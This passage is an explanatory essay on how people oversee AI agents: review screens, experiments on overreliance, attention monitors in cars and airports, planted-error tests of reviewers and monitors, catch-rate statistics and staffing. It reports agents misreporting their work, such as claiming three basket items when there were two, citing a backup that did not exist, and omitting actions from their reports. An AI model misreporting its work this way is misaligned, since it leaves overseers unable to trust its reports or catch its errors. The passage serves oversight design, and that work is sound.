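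**Reviewing related changes together** replaces a series of separate prompts. When the agent finishes a unit of work, the employee sees all the changes in a diff, which shows the old and new versions side by side. In a list of 40 address corrections, the one that also changes the customer's name stands out. A batch can also expose an error that no single action would, such as two refunds for the same order. But one careless click now approves 40 changes, so a batch should contain only changes made for the same reason.

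Finally, the screen can **list requirements and assumptions beside the result**. A requirement is something that must be true if the result is right, such as "every deleted account has a matching account that remains". An assumption is a choice the agent made because nobody had told it what to do.

### The experiment with 199 people

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons. It identified the right ingredient to remove for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested removing one already low in carbohydrate.

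Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. With the forcing designs, people either decided first and could then revise their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

| How often people picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
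|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to check for themselves more than tripled the share who got the answer right. But people who had never seen the AI's suggestion did much better, so forcing recovered only a little less than half of the accuracy lost by seeing it.

Forcing also made no significant difference across all the meals. The AI was wrong about a quarter of them, so the figures imply that people using the forcing designs were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. That gap could be chance, but forcing may well lead people to reject some good advice. If the same pattern held where only 1% of suggestions were wrong, forcing would prevent about 0.2 errors per 100 decisions and cause about 5. Forcing would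 then be worthwhile only if accepting a bad suggestion were at least 26 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Approving a faulty bulk deletion is easily that much worse than rejecting a sound one, which usually causes only a short delay.

The paper gives only limited support to another finding it is often cited for, that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. People who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. But the average rating for wanting to use the system did not differ significantly with forcing (3.62 out of 5) and without it (3.78). Neither the ratings nor the results differed significantly among the three forcing designs. People did find the forcing designs more complex.

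The dislike was clearer among people with a high "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They rated forcing at 3.44 and the simpler designs at 3.75, although forcing helped them more than it helped others. Both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the high scorers got significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

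### What later studies found

Forcing people to check for themselves has not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The paper also cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

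These results may have a common explanation, which is that a pause is useful if there is something to check during it. People can look again at a photograph of a meal but can't look up whether a patient will become violent. The studies differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it is encouraging for the invented company, where reviewers can look up most of the evidence with a database query.

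Making the evidence harder to use seems a poor way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, of 264 and 210 people, in which showing some participants only part of the AI's explanation reduced overreliance. But according to *AI Watchdog*, people relied even less on wrong answers when they could see the complete solution.

The wording of a review screen can also affect people's decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only described the situation, their decisions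 stayed unbiased. A review screen should therefore show descriptions such as "this account placed an order last week" and leave out recommendations such as "recommended: delete".

The study closest to an agent's work had less encouraging results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

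People who identified assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the "what if" question. According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but it did not do significantly better than no prompt. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate answer were lower in the assumptions group than in the group with no prompt. Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, but it brought no significant improvement either.

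Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such a prompt can help at its best. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know how to begin checking it. Looking for an assumption led this person back to a step of the plan that relied on information missing from the source material. Others reopened source documents they had barely looked at. The prompt can evidently give a willing reviewer somewhere to start, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that it will make most people catch more errors.

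### Three studies of a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent operates a web browser much as a person would, by clicking, scrolling and typing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's computer-use agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

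In the first study, people used the agent's existing screen, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online basket, to collect a website's tuna appetisers, and to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the right figure. People found the step-by-step record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

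The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. People also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

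For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the text, code or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary screen | New screen | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
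| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new screen, but the interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison leaves out the errors they missed.

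The new screen improved accuracy only slightly. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, and that accuracy rose because they rejected two fewer right answers with the new one. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident about it with the new screen. An overseer who misses an error but feels unsure may still ask a colleague, while a confident one will probably move on.

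The green ticks are one likely reason for the extra confidence, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had this effect. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a tick. A company building such a screen could base the ticks on a database check instead, which would be a quite different test of the idea.

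### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the worst results.

A language model can produce a sensible method and then make a mistake in carrying it out. Plans and summaries leave out the details where the mistake occurred. People naturally judge work by its process, because a colleague who describes a sensible method has usually understood the task.

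How much a reviewer can learn from a sensible-looking process depends on how much more often it accompanies good work than bad. Suppose 95% of an agent's harmless actions come with a sensible account, and so do 85% of its harmful ones. If 1% of all actions are harmful, an action with a sensible account still has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful. An employee who reads the account may feel they have checked the action when they have learned almost nothing about whether it is harmful.

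A summary of what the agent did also omits what it failed to do. One participant in the third study could check individual facts but had no way to tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

Review screens should still show some of the process. People using the specification found it hard to follow without the surrounding steps and opened the full record more often. Seeing the process helps reviewers navigate the evidence, as long as they don't treat the process itself as evidence.

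### Editing plans and stepping in

People could also judge the agent's process before it starts, when they can still change it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent to complete six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Half of them could edit the agent's plan. Half, chosen separately, could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan.

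Three of the six plans were flawed. For example, one combined two currency transactions into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. Among people who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21%, depending on the task and group, distrusted a flawed plan. People who could edit the plans were no better at telling good ones from bad.

Editing improved the currency plan somewhat, but it lowered the average quality of the plans from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7, because people damaged plans that had been correct. Buçinca's figures show the same problem. When most of the work is already right, a reviewer who is invited to change it has many chances to make it worse.

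In a study by He and colleagues, letting people intervene while the agent worked clearly helped with one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Intervention raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%, presumably because people could see the wrong choice next to what they had asked for. It had no consistent benefit on the other tasks, and taking part in planning made the work more mentally demanding. The study used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, so the failure rates are out of date, but people probably still tend to trust a plausible plan.

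### Linking each claim to its evidence

The new screen in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study is a claim-to-evidence display, in which every statement links to the record that supports it. Without these links, an employee who doubts that an agent made a backup would have to search a long log for the record, and may not bother. *AI Watchdog* cites related work on data analysis in which people got better at checking and steering an AI when they could see and edit its assumptions and intermediate goals.

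A link's value depends on what it leads to. In the first study, one participant was adding side dishes to a pizza order. The agent recorded adding three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Linking the claim "I added three items" to the basket would have exposed the error, while linking it to the agent's record would have made the false claim look better supported.

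The company could link each of the agent's claims to the strongest evidence available. A log entry from the surrounding software is better evidence than the agent's own statement, and the current state of the database is usually better than either. For example, "I backed up the accounts" should link to the backup file, with its size and the time the storage system created it.

The screen should make it obvious when a claim has nothing to link to. The display in the third study had separate symbols for requirements that the agent had met, those that the evidence contradicted, and those that the agent had found no information about. The last symbol matters because people can easily read missing evidence as reassurance. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose comparing agents' summaries with the raw action logs to find where they differ.

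Links also do not reveal actions that the agent never mentions, and agents' reports leave out most of what they do. So the screen also needs to list any change to live data that no claim covers. A language model could match claims with log entries, but it would sometimes match them wrongly. The researchers made their links by hand, so their results do not account for such errors.

### A screen for one bulk deletion

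Suppose that customer service has reported about 40 duplicate accounts at the invented company. An agent proposes a command to delete them, but its faulty filter selects 340 accounts, including 300 live ones. The employee who has to approve the command could work down a screen like this:

| What the employee sees or does | Where it comes from | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the original request | The message that started the task | The agent is doing something that nobody asked for |
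| Enters the number of accounts they expect to delete, then sees the real number | The employee, then the database | The filter is too broad: 340 accounts instead of 40 |
| Marks five accounts "delete" or "keep", with the most recent orders first | The database | Live accounts are among the duplicates |
| Reads the requirements, such as "every deleted account has a match that remains" | Automatic checks on the database | A customer would lose their only account |
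| Reads the assumptions, such as "same surname and postcode means same customer" | The agent's command, in plain words | The agent has misunderstood what a duplicate is |
| Opens the agent's explanation, with each claim linked to a record | The agent, the action log and the storage system | The agent says that it made a backup, but there is no backup |
| Chooses what the decision rests on, then approves, refuses or asks for a narrower deletion | The employee | The employee has relied on something that they did not check |

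The explanation comes near the end so that it cannot anchor the reviewer's earlier answers. The last step offers more options than yes or no because neither answer suits a reviewer who thinks 40 of the 340 deletions are right. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study also asked for more options than yes or no.

The order in which the accounts appear makes a big difference. With 300 live accounts among the 340, even five picked at random would almost certainly include a live one. But if only 10 had been live, a random five would include one just 14% of the time. Sorting by most recent purchase would put the live accounts at the top if their owners had bought something recently. It would miss a customer with a large unused credit who hasn't bought anything for a year, so the screen could also show the accounts with the highest balances.

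A refund needs a much simpler review screen. The employee sees the order, the original payment and the complaint, then enters the refund amount and recipient before seeing the agent's proposal. Comparing the two could reveal an amount based on a misread policy or a refund to the wrong person. The screen should also show other refunds for the same order, in case another agent has already paid.

This screen is a sketch, and the experiments support some parts of it better than others. Hossain and colleagues found that more context helped people refuse unsafe requests, and Buçinca's results support having people decide before they see the AI's answer. The evidence for the prompts about assumptions is weak. The company would have to test the whole screen on its own employees, because a screen with seven elements could easily go unread even if each element is useful.

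### When friction is worth the time

One objection to these screens is that they take time and people will find a way around them. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, a researcher named Riva says that users of consumer products and people making routine decisions typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, no matter how much their decisions improve. Riva thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to accept the effort. Many users of coding agents have switched off their permission prompts, which supports Riva's first claim.

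Even without a "skip" button, an employee in a hurry could type any number as an estimate, mark five accounts without reading them, and choose the first reason offered. Answers are harder to fake when the employee has to look at the evidence to find them. For instance, the screen could ask for the date of the most recent order among the accounts. A correct answer would not prove that the employee had thought about the accounts, but someone who had just typed yesterday's date would at least have had the chance to wonder why an account with such a recent order was on the list.

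It is better to use friction rarely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The company can estimate which cases those are from its earlier figures, which put an employee's time at about $1 a minute. If the full screen takes two minutes longer than an ordinary prompt, it costs an extra $2 per deletion. If one bulk deletion in a thousand would cause a $100,000 loss, the screen covers that cost by catching two more of every 100 harmful deletions. At five bulk deletions a day, it would take ten extra minutes.

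The same screen would not be worth using for the company's 100 small refunds a day. If about one of them is wrong, spending two extra minutes on each would cost $200 a day and save at most $60.

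## Measuring whether overseers are paying attention

A company that wants to test its review screen has to decide what counts as success. An employee can feel attentive without looking closely, and can look closely without catching anything. The new screen that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, for instance, made people more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, separate three senses of oversight:

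- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work.
- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as running a test or rereading the requirements.
- Effective oversight is whether they find the error and fix it.

An employee at the invented company who scrolls through all 340 accounts and then approves the faulty deletion might do well on the first two and fail the third.

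### An experiment with 36 programmers

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

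Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it, so asking overseers whether they are sure reveals very little about whether they caught a defect.

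Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, but only for comparing different checks by the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves high were not more thorough than those who rated themselves low.

Nearly everyone did some checking. The researchers traced how far it got:

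| What participants did | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A log that records only that someone ran a test doesn't show which test it was. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect on their screens and did not realise what it meant.

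Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Neither reliably predicted whether someone would catch a defect, but the time they spent was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to fixing the code after they found the defect. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it. Software that treats an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could therefore misjudge people who are reading.

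A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. These results come from only 12 and six people respectively, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The researchers still found a gap after allowing for the differences between tasks, but they treat it as suggestive. Across the whole experiment, people were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

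### Checks that require only a response

Many trains have a vigilance device that prompts the driver at intervals and applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button. The device can detect a driver who has collapsed or fallen asleep, but not one who has stopped watching the track, because pressing the button can become a habit.

Steering-wheel sensors have the same weakness. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. Its Autopilot system steered and controlled the speed while the driver was supposed to watch the road. The car measured attention by checking whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver didn't, the car showed a reminder, then escalated to louder warnings, and eventually stopped.

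The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles. Roughly half came while they had at least one hand on the wheel, so many were false alarms. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but in the seconds around each reminder they looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. Counting only escalations would therefore have made them seem more attentive. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that the system can train people to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

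An "Are you still there?" message on a review screen would have the same problem, as would an approve button that stays grey for 30 seconds. Both can show that someone is at the desk, but the employee can answer the message or wait to click the button while thinking about something else.

### Cameras that follow the driver's eyes

A camera-based driver monitor estimates where the driver is looking from head and eye position. This is more direct than a steering-wheel sensor, but designers still have to decide which gaze patterns count as attention. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two 2024 crashes that show how that decision can go wrong. Both involved Fords in which the driver could let go of the wheel but had to keep watching the road.

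In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 mph without braking, killing that car's driver. During the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked mostly at the centre screen and glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second. The Ford's attention monitor normally warned drivers after they looked away for five continuous seconds, but even a split-second glance at the road restarted the countdown. It rated the driver as attentive throughout those last five seconds.

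In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. Investigators believe the driver was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When they recreated the position in a similar car, the monitor classed looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. The driver was also impaired and speeding, so the monitor's mistake was only part of the problem.

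Some rules are stricter. To get the top rating from Euro NCAP, which tests the safety of cars sold in Europe, a monitor must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds looking away within any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a monitor that met this standard would probably have warned them. Since July 2026, the European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars.

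The NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a wheel sensor better than a wheel sensor alone. That judgement is reasonable, but an investigation of two crashes can't show how many other crashes the cameras prevented. Measuring that would require comparing similar drivers with and without camera monitoring.

A company would probably learn even less from cameras about people who review an agent's work. Looking away from the road is dangerous because the driver can't see a stopped car. But an employee can look straight at an error in a log and not understand it, like the participants who missed a defect their own tests had revealed.

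### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airports measure whether security officers catch errors of a particular kind, namely overlooked weapons. Many use threat image projection, which works like this:

1. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag. It typically does this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
2. The officer presses a button on noticing anything suspicious.
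3. The software immediately tells the officer whether it had planted an item, and records a hit or a miss.
4. If the item was planted, the officer inspects the bag again without it. If not, staff examine the bag further.

The second inspection in step 4 is essential, because a bag with a planted gun could also contain a real knife.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted items that 728 officers at a European airport had seen over four years. They compared the officers' scores on these items with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a covert item. The scores therefore help predict detection of real items, but they overstate it, because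 officers caught a smaller share of the covert items (79%) than of the planted ones.

Some planted items are easier to spot because they look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 officers examine images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the item looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Officers caught these badly aligned items more often, but the researchers estimate that removing the flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

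Familiarity with the test images may matter more. Scores rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, which replaced at least 10% of its images each year. The officers may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognise the images.

Airports use planted items partly to improve detection. Planting items makes targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect, and gives officers feedback they almost never get from real threats. This is plausible, but neither study compared officers who saw planted items with officers who didn't. Dissanayake and colleagues provide some indirect support. After the first three tasks, they showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 28% to 51%. People did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. One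 participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Because everyone saw their results, practice could explain some of the improvement.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research propose similar tests for the people who review AI agents inside AI companies. According to them, companies have let outsiders plant failures to test automated monitors, but nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag. (Anthropic's swapped-prompt experiment tested people who approve commands, which is a different job.)

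What a planted error tests depends on where the company plants it. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. An error planted among those 50 would test the reader, while one planted in an agent's activity would also test whether the monitor flags it and whether anyone reads the flag. At the invented company, if an alert picks up 70% of harmful actions and the employee recognises 70% of those, together they catch only 49%.

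A planted error must not become a real one. Suppose that the company wants to know whether an employee would notice live accounts in a bulk deletion. It could adapt the airport method as follows:

1. The software pauses a real deletion request and makes a copy for display, with some live accounts added to the list.
2. The copy has no working command behind it, so approving it does nothing. As a second safeguard, the database rejects any request that carries the test's identification number.
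3. Once the employee answers, the screen reveals the test and shows what was wrong.
4. The employee then sees the original request and makes the real decision.
5. If the employee tries to contact a customer about the deletion, or doesn't answer within an hour, the software ends the test.

Planting defects in code needs more care, because another developer or agent might copy a defect before the review ends. The company could plant the defect in a private copy of the code that nobody can merge, and delete that copy after the review.

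The planted errors should resemble the agent's own, so past incidents are a good source. They should also vary in difficulty. In Dissanayake's experiment, people caught the easiest silent defect about nine times as often as the hardest, so a company could raise or lower its catch rate considerably by choosing which errors to plant. To compare one month with the next, it needs to plant a similar mix of easy and hard errors in both. The employee who answers 22 prompts a day could see one planted error a day, about 4% of the total, which is close to the top of the airports' range.

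### What 14 catches out of 20 can show

After four working weeks, the employee has seen 20 planted errors and caught 14, or 70%. The true catch rate could be quite different, because 20 is a small sample. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If c is the share caught and n is the number planted, the limits of the 95% interval are

[c + z²/2n ± z√(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

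with z = 1.96. For 14 out of 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The employee may be missing half of the errors or only one in seven. With 70 out of 100, the interval would be 60% to 78%.

Small changes are therefore hard to detect. If the employee catches 10 of 20 planted errors the next month, the fall from 70% to 50% could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a real fall of that size would take roughly 90 planted errors in each period. The company can reach that number sooner by pooling results from several employees, but the pooled results only show how the team is doing, not any one person.

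The company can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose the employee caught 8 real errors in the same month. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 11 real errors (8 / 0.7), and the employee missed about 3. The ends of the interval give a range of 1 to 9 missed errors. If the planted errors were easier to catch than the real ones, as at the airport, the employee missed more.

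### Review time and disagreement rates

Planted errors take effort to make, so companies also look at records they already have, such as how long each review took. Review times help detect skipped reviews, but they are weaker evidence that a review was careful. If nobody could read a list of 340 accounts in less than a minute, an employee who approved it after four seconds did not read it. An employee who approved it after ten minutes may have spent some of that time on a phone call. Because people read at different speeds, it makes sense to compare each employee's review times with their own usual times on similar work.

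Comparing how well overseers catch planted errors at different points in a shift can also help show whether their attention is fading. CASRA (2018), a Swiss airport security research centre, cites a study that tracked officers' performance with planted images and found that it fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

The disagreement rate, the share of an agent's proposals that the employee refuses or changes, is harder to interpret. If p is the share of proposals that are harmful, h the share of those that the employee catches, and f the share of harmless ones that the employee wrongly refuses, then

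disagreement rate = ph + (1 − p)f

Suppose that the rate at the invented company falls by half between January and June. The agent may have improved, or the employee may have stopped looking:

| | Harmful proposals | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones refused | Disagreement rate | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 16 of 20 |
| June, if the agent has improved | 1% | 80% | 2% | 2.8% | 16 of 20 |
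| June, if the employee is tired | 5% | 20% | 2% | 2.9% | 4 of 20 |

The disagreement rate is almost the same in both versions of June, but one catches 16 of the 20 planted errors and the other catches four. Even with only 20 planted errors, that difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The 95% interval for the catch rate is 58% to 92% for 16 catches and 8% to 42% for four.

A third possibility is that the agent has stopped making obvious errors and now makes subtle ones. The employee would still catch the old planted errors but miss the new real ones. To detect this, the company can record whether each real defect was found during review, between review and release, or after release, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests. If more defects turn up late while the catch rate for planted errors stays high, the planted errors have become too easy.

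*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high disagreement rate is not necessarily good. An employee who rewords every email the agent drafts but never checks the recipient will have a high disagreement rate. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, deals with this by recording whether an edit kept the agent's decision or replaced it. Rewording a refund message would keep the decision, while changing the refund amount would replace it.

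The errors that reviewers miss are among the cases where they agreed with the agent, so the company has to check those cases too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of them for rubber-stamping. If the audits find no problems, the company may want to stop reviewing that kind of work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests stopping only after about 3/q clean audits, where q is the highest error rate the company would accept without review. If that rate is 1%, the company would need about 300 clean audits.

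### Surveillance and gaming

Some ways of measuring attention are much more intrusive than others. An employer that tracked its reviewers' eyes and heartbeats would collect very personal data that, on Dissanayake's evidence, would not show who was catching errors. Planting errors requires only a record of each decision. Because it involves deception, the company should tell employees that it plants errors and who will see the results, without saying when the errors will appear. The airport officers knew that the system was monitoring them.

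The results can have serious consequences for the people tested. EU rules require extra training for airport officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. A score then needs to reflect real differences between people more than luck. Psychologists measure this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. Buser and colleagues cite 0.7 as enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score affects someone's job. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

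kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

In the first half-year of the airport's data, officers' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 with 93 planted items and 0.9 with 357. By the last half-year, the scores had become so similar that a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 items, more than any officer saw. At one planted error a day, the invented company would need about a year and a half to reach even 357, so it should be very cautious about using the scores to discipline anyone.

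People also adapt to whatever their employer rewards. If the company sets a target for review time, employees can leave the page open while they do something else. If it sets one for disagreement, they can make trivial edits. A target for catching planted errors is harder to fake, but employees can warn one another about the current set, or refuse anything slightly odd. The airport could not tell how often officers rejected bags just for looking odd, because its system counted all rejected bags together, including many rejected for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. The company should therefore count wrongly refused actions as well as caught errors.

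Targets can also conflict, since an employee with a quota of prompts per hour loses time by investigating a doubtful one. If most of the team misses the same planted deletion, the most likely cause is the screen or the workload, which retraining one employee will not fix.

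## Staffing, practice and the work of oversight

A company can estimate an overseer's workload before it assigns the job. It needs to know how much work each agent sends to a person, how long that work takes to do carefully, and how much of the day to keep free for hard cases.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Suppose that ten agents take the invented company's 1,000 daily actions. One employee answers the 22 approval prompts, audits 50 actions at random, and responds to an alert that catches 70% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The minutes per item are guesses, which the company would replace with measurements:

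| Work | Items a day | Minutes each | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | 22 | 5 | 110 |
| Real alerts, including repairs | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| False alarms | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Random audits | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Total | 89 | | 225 |

Each agent therefore creates 22.5 minutes of work a day. If breaks, meetings and training take two hours of an eight-hour day, the employee has 360 minutes left for reviewing. The company might plan to fill 70% of that time:

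agents per person = (360 × 0.7) / 22.5 = 11.2

One employee can supervise 11 such agents. With 50 agents, the company would need five employees.

The other 30% is a margin for hard cases and busy periods. With ten agents, the employee has 135 spare minutes. That is enough to turn two of the day's five-minute reviews into one-hour investigations, but not three. Prompts and alerts also arrive irregularly, so they queue. In a standard model of a queue with one reviewer, the average wait is

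wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If a review takes five minutes, the average wait is about 12 minutes when the reviewer is busy 70% of the time, 45 minutes at 90%, and 95 minutes at 95%. An employee with a long queue has an obvious reason to click faster. Daily averages can hide this problem. If half of the 225 minutes of work arrives between nine and eleven in the morning, the employee is busy 94% of that time.

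The review times have to come from careful reviews, such as those in which people caught planted errors. Suppose tired employees have started spending two minutes on each prompt instead of five. A company that used their average in the formula would conclude that one person could supervise 15 agents, and the extra work would make careful review impossible.

Giving each person fewer agents is not always safer. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* warns that too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because attention slips and people lose track of the situation. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and those on night shifts would have almost nothing to do. A company may do better to hold risky actions until morning.

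### Handing work back to people

One way to keep overseers involved is to have them do some of the work themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three 30-minute sessions, using much the same flight task as the 1993 complacency experiment. Automation handled the engine-status task, and participants had to catch its failures. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had been catching too few failures took it over, and in the control groups no one did.

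All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups given the ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterward. That work was an extra task, not a rest, so the benefit probably came from engaging with the engines again. But the experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it cannot show whether the effect would last until the next day.

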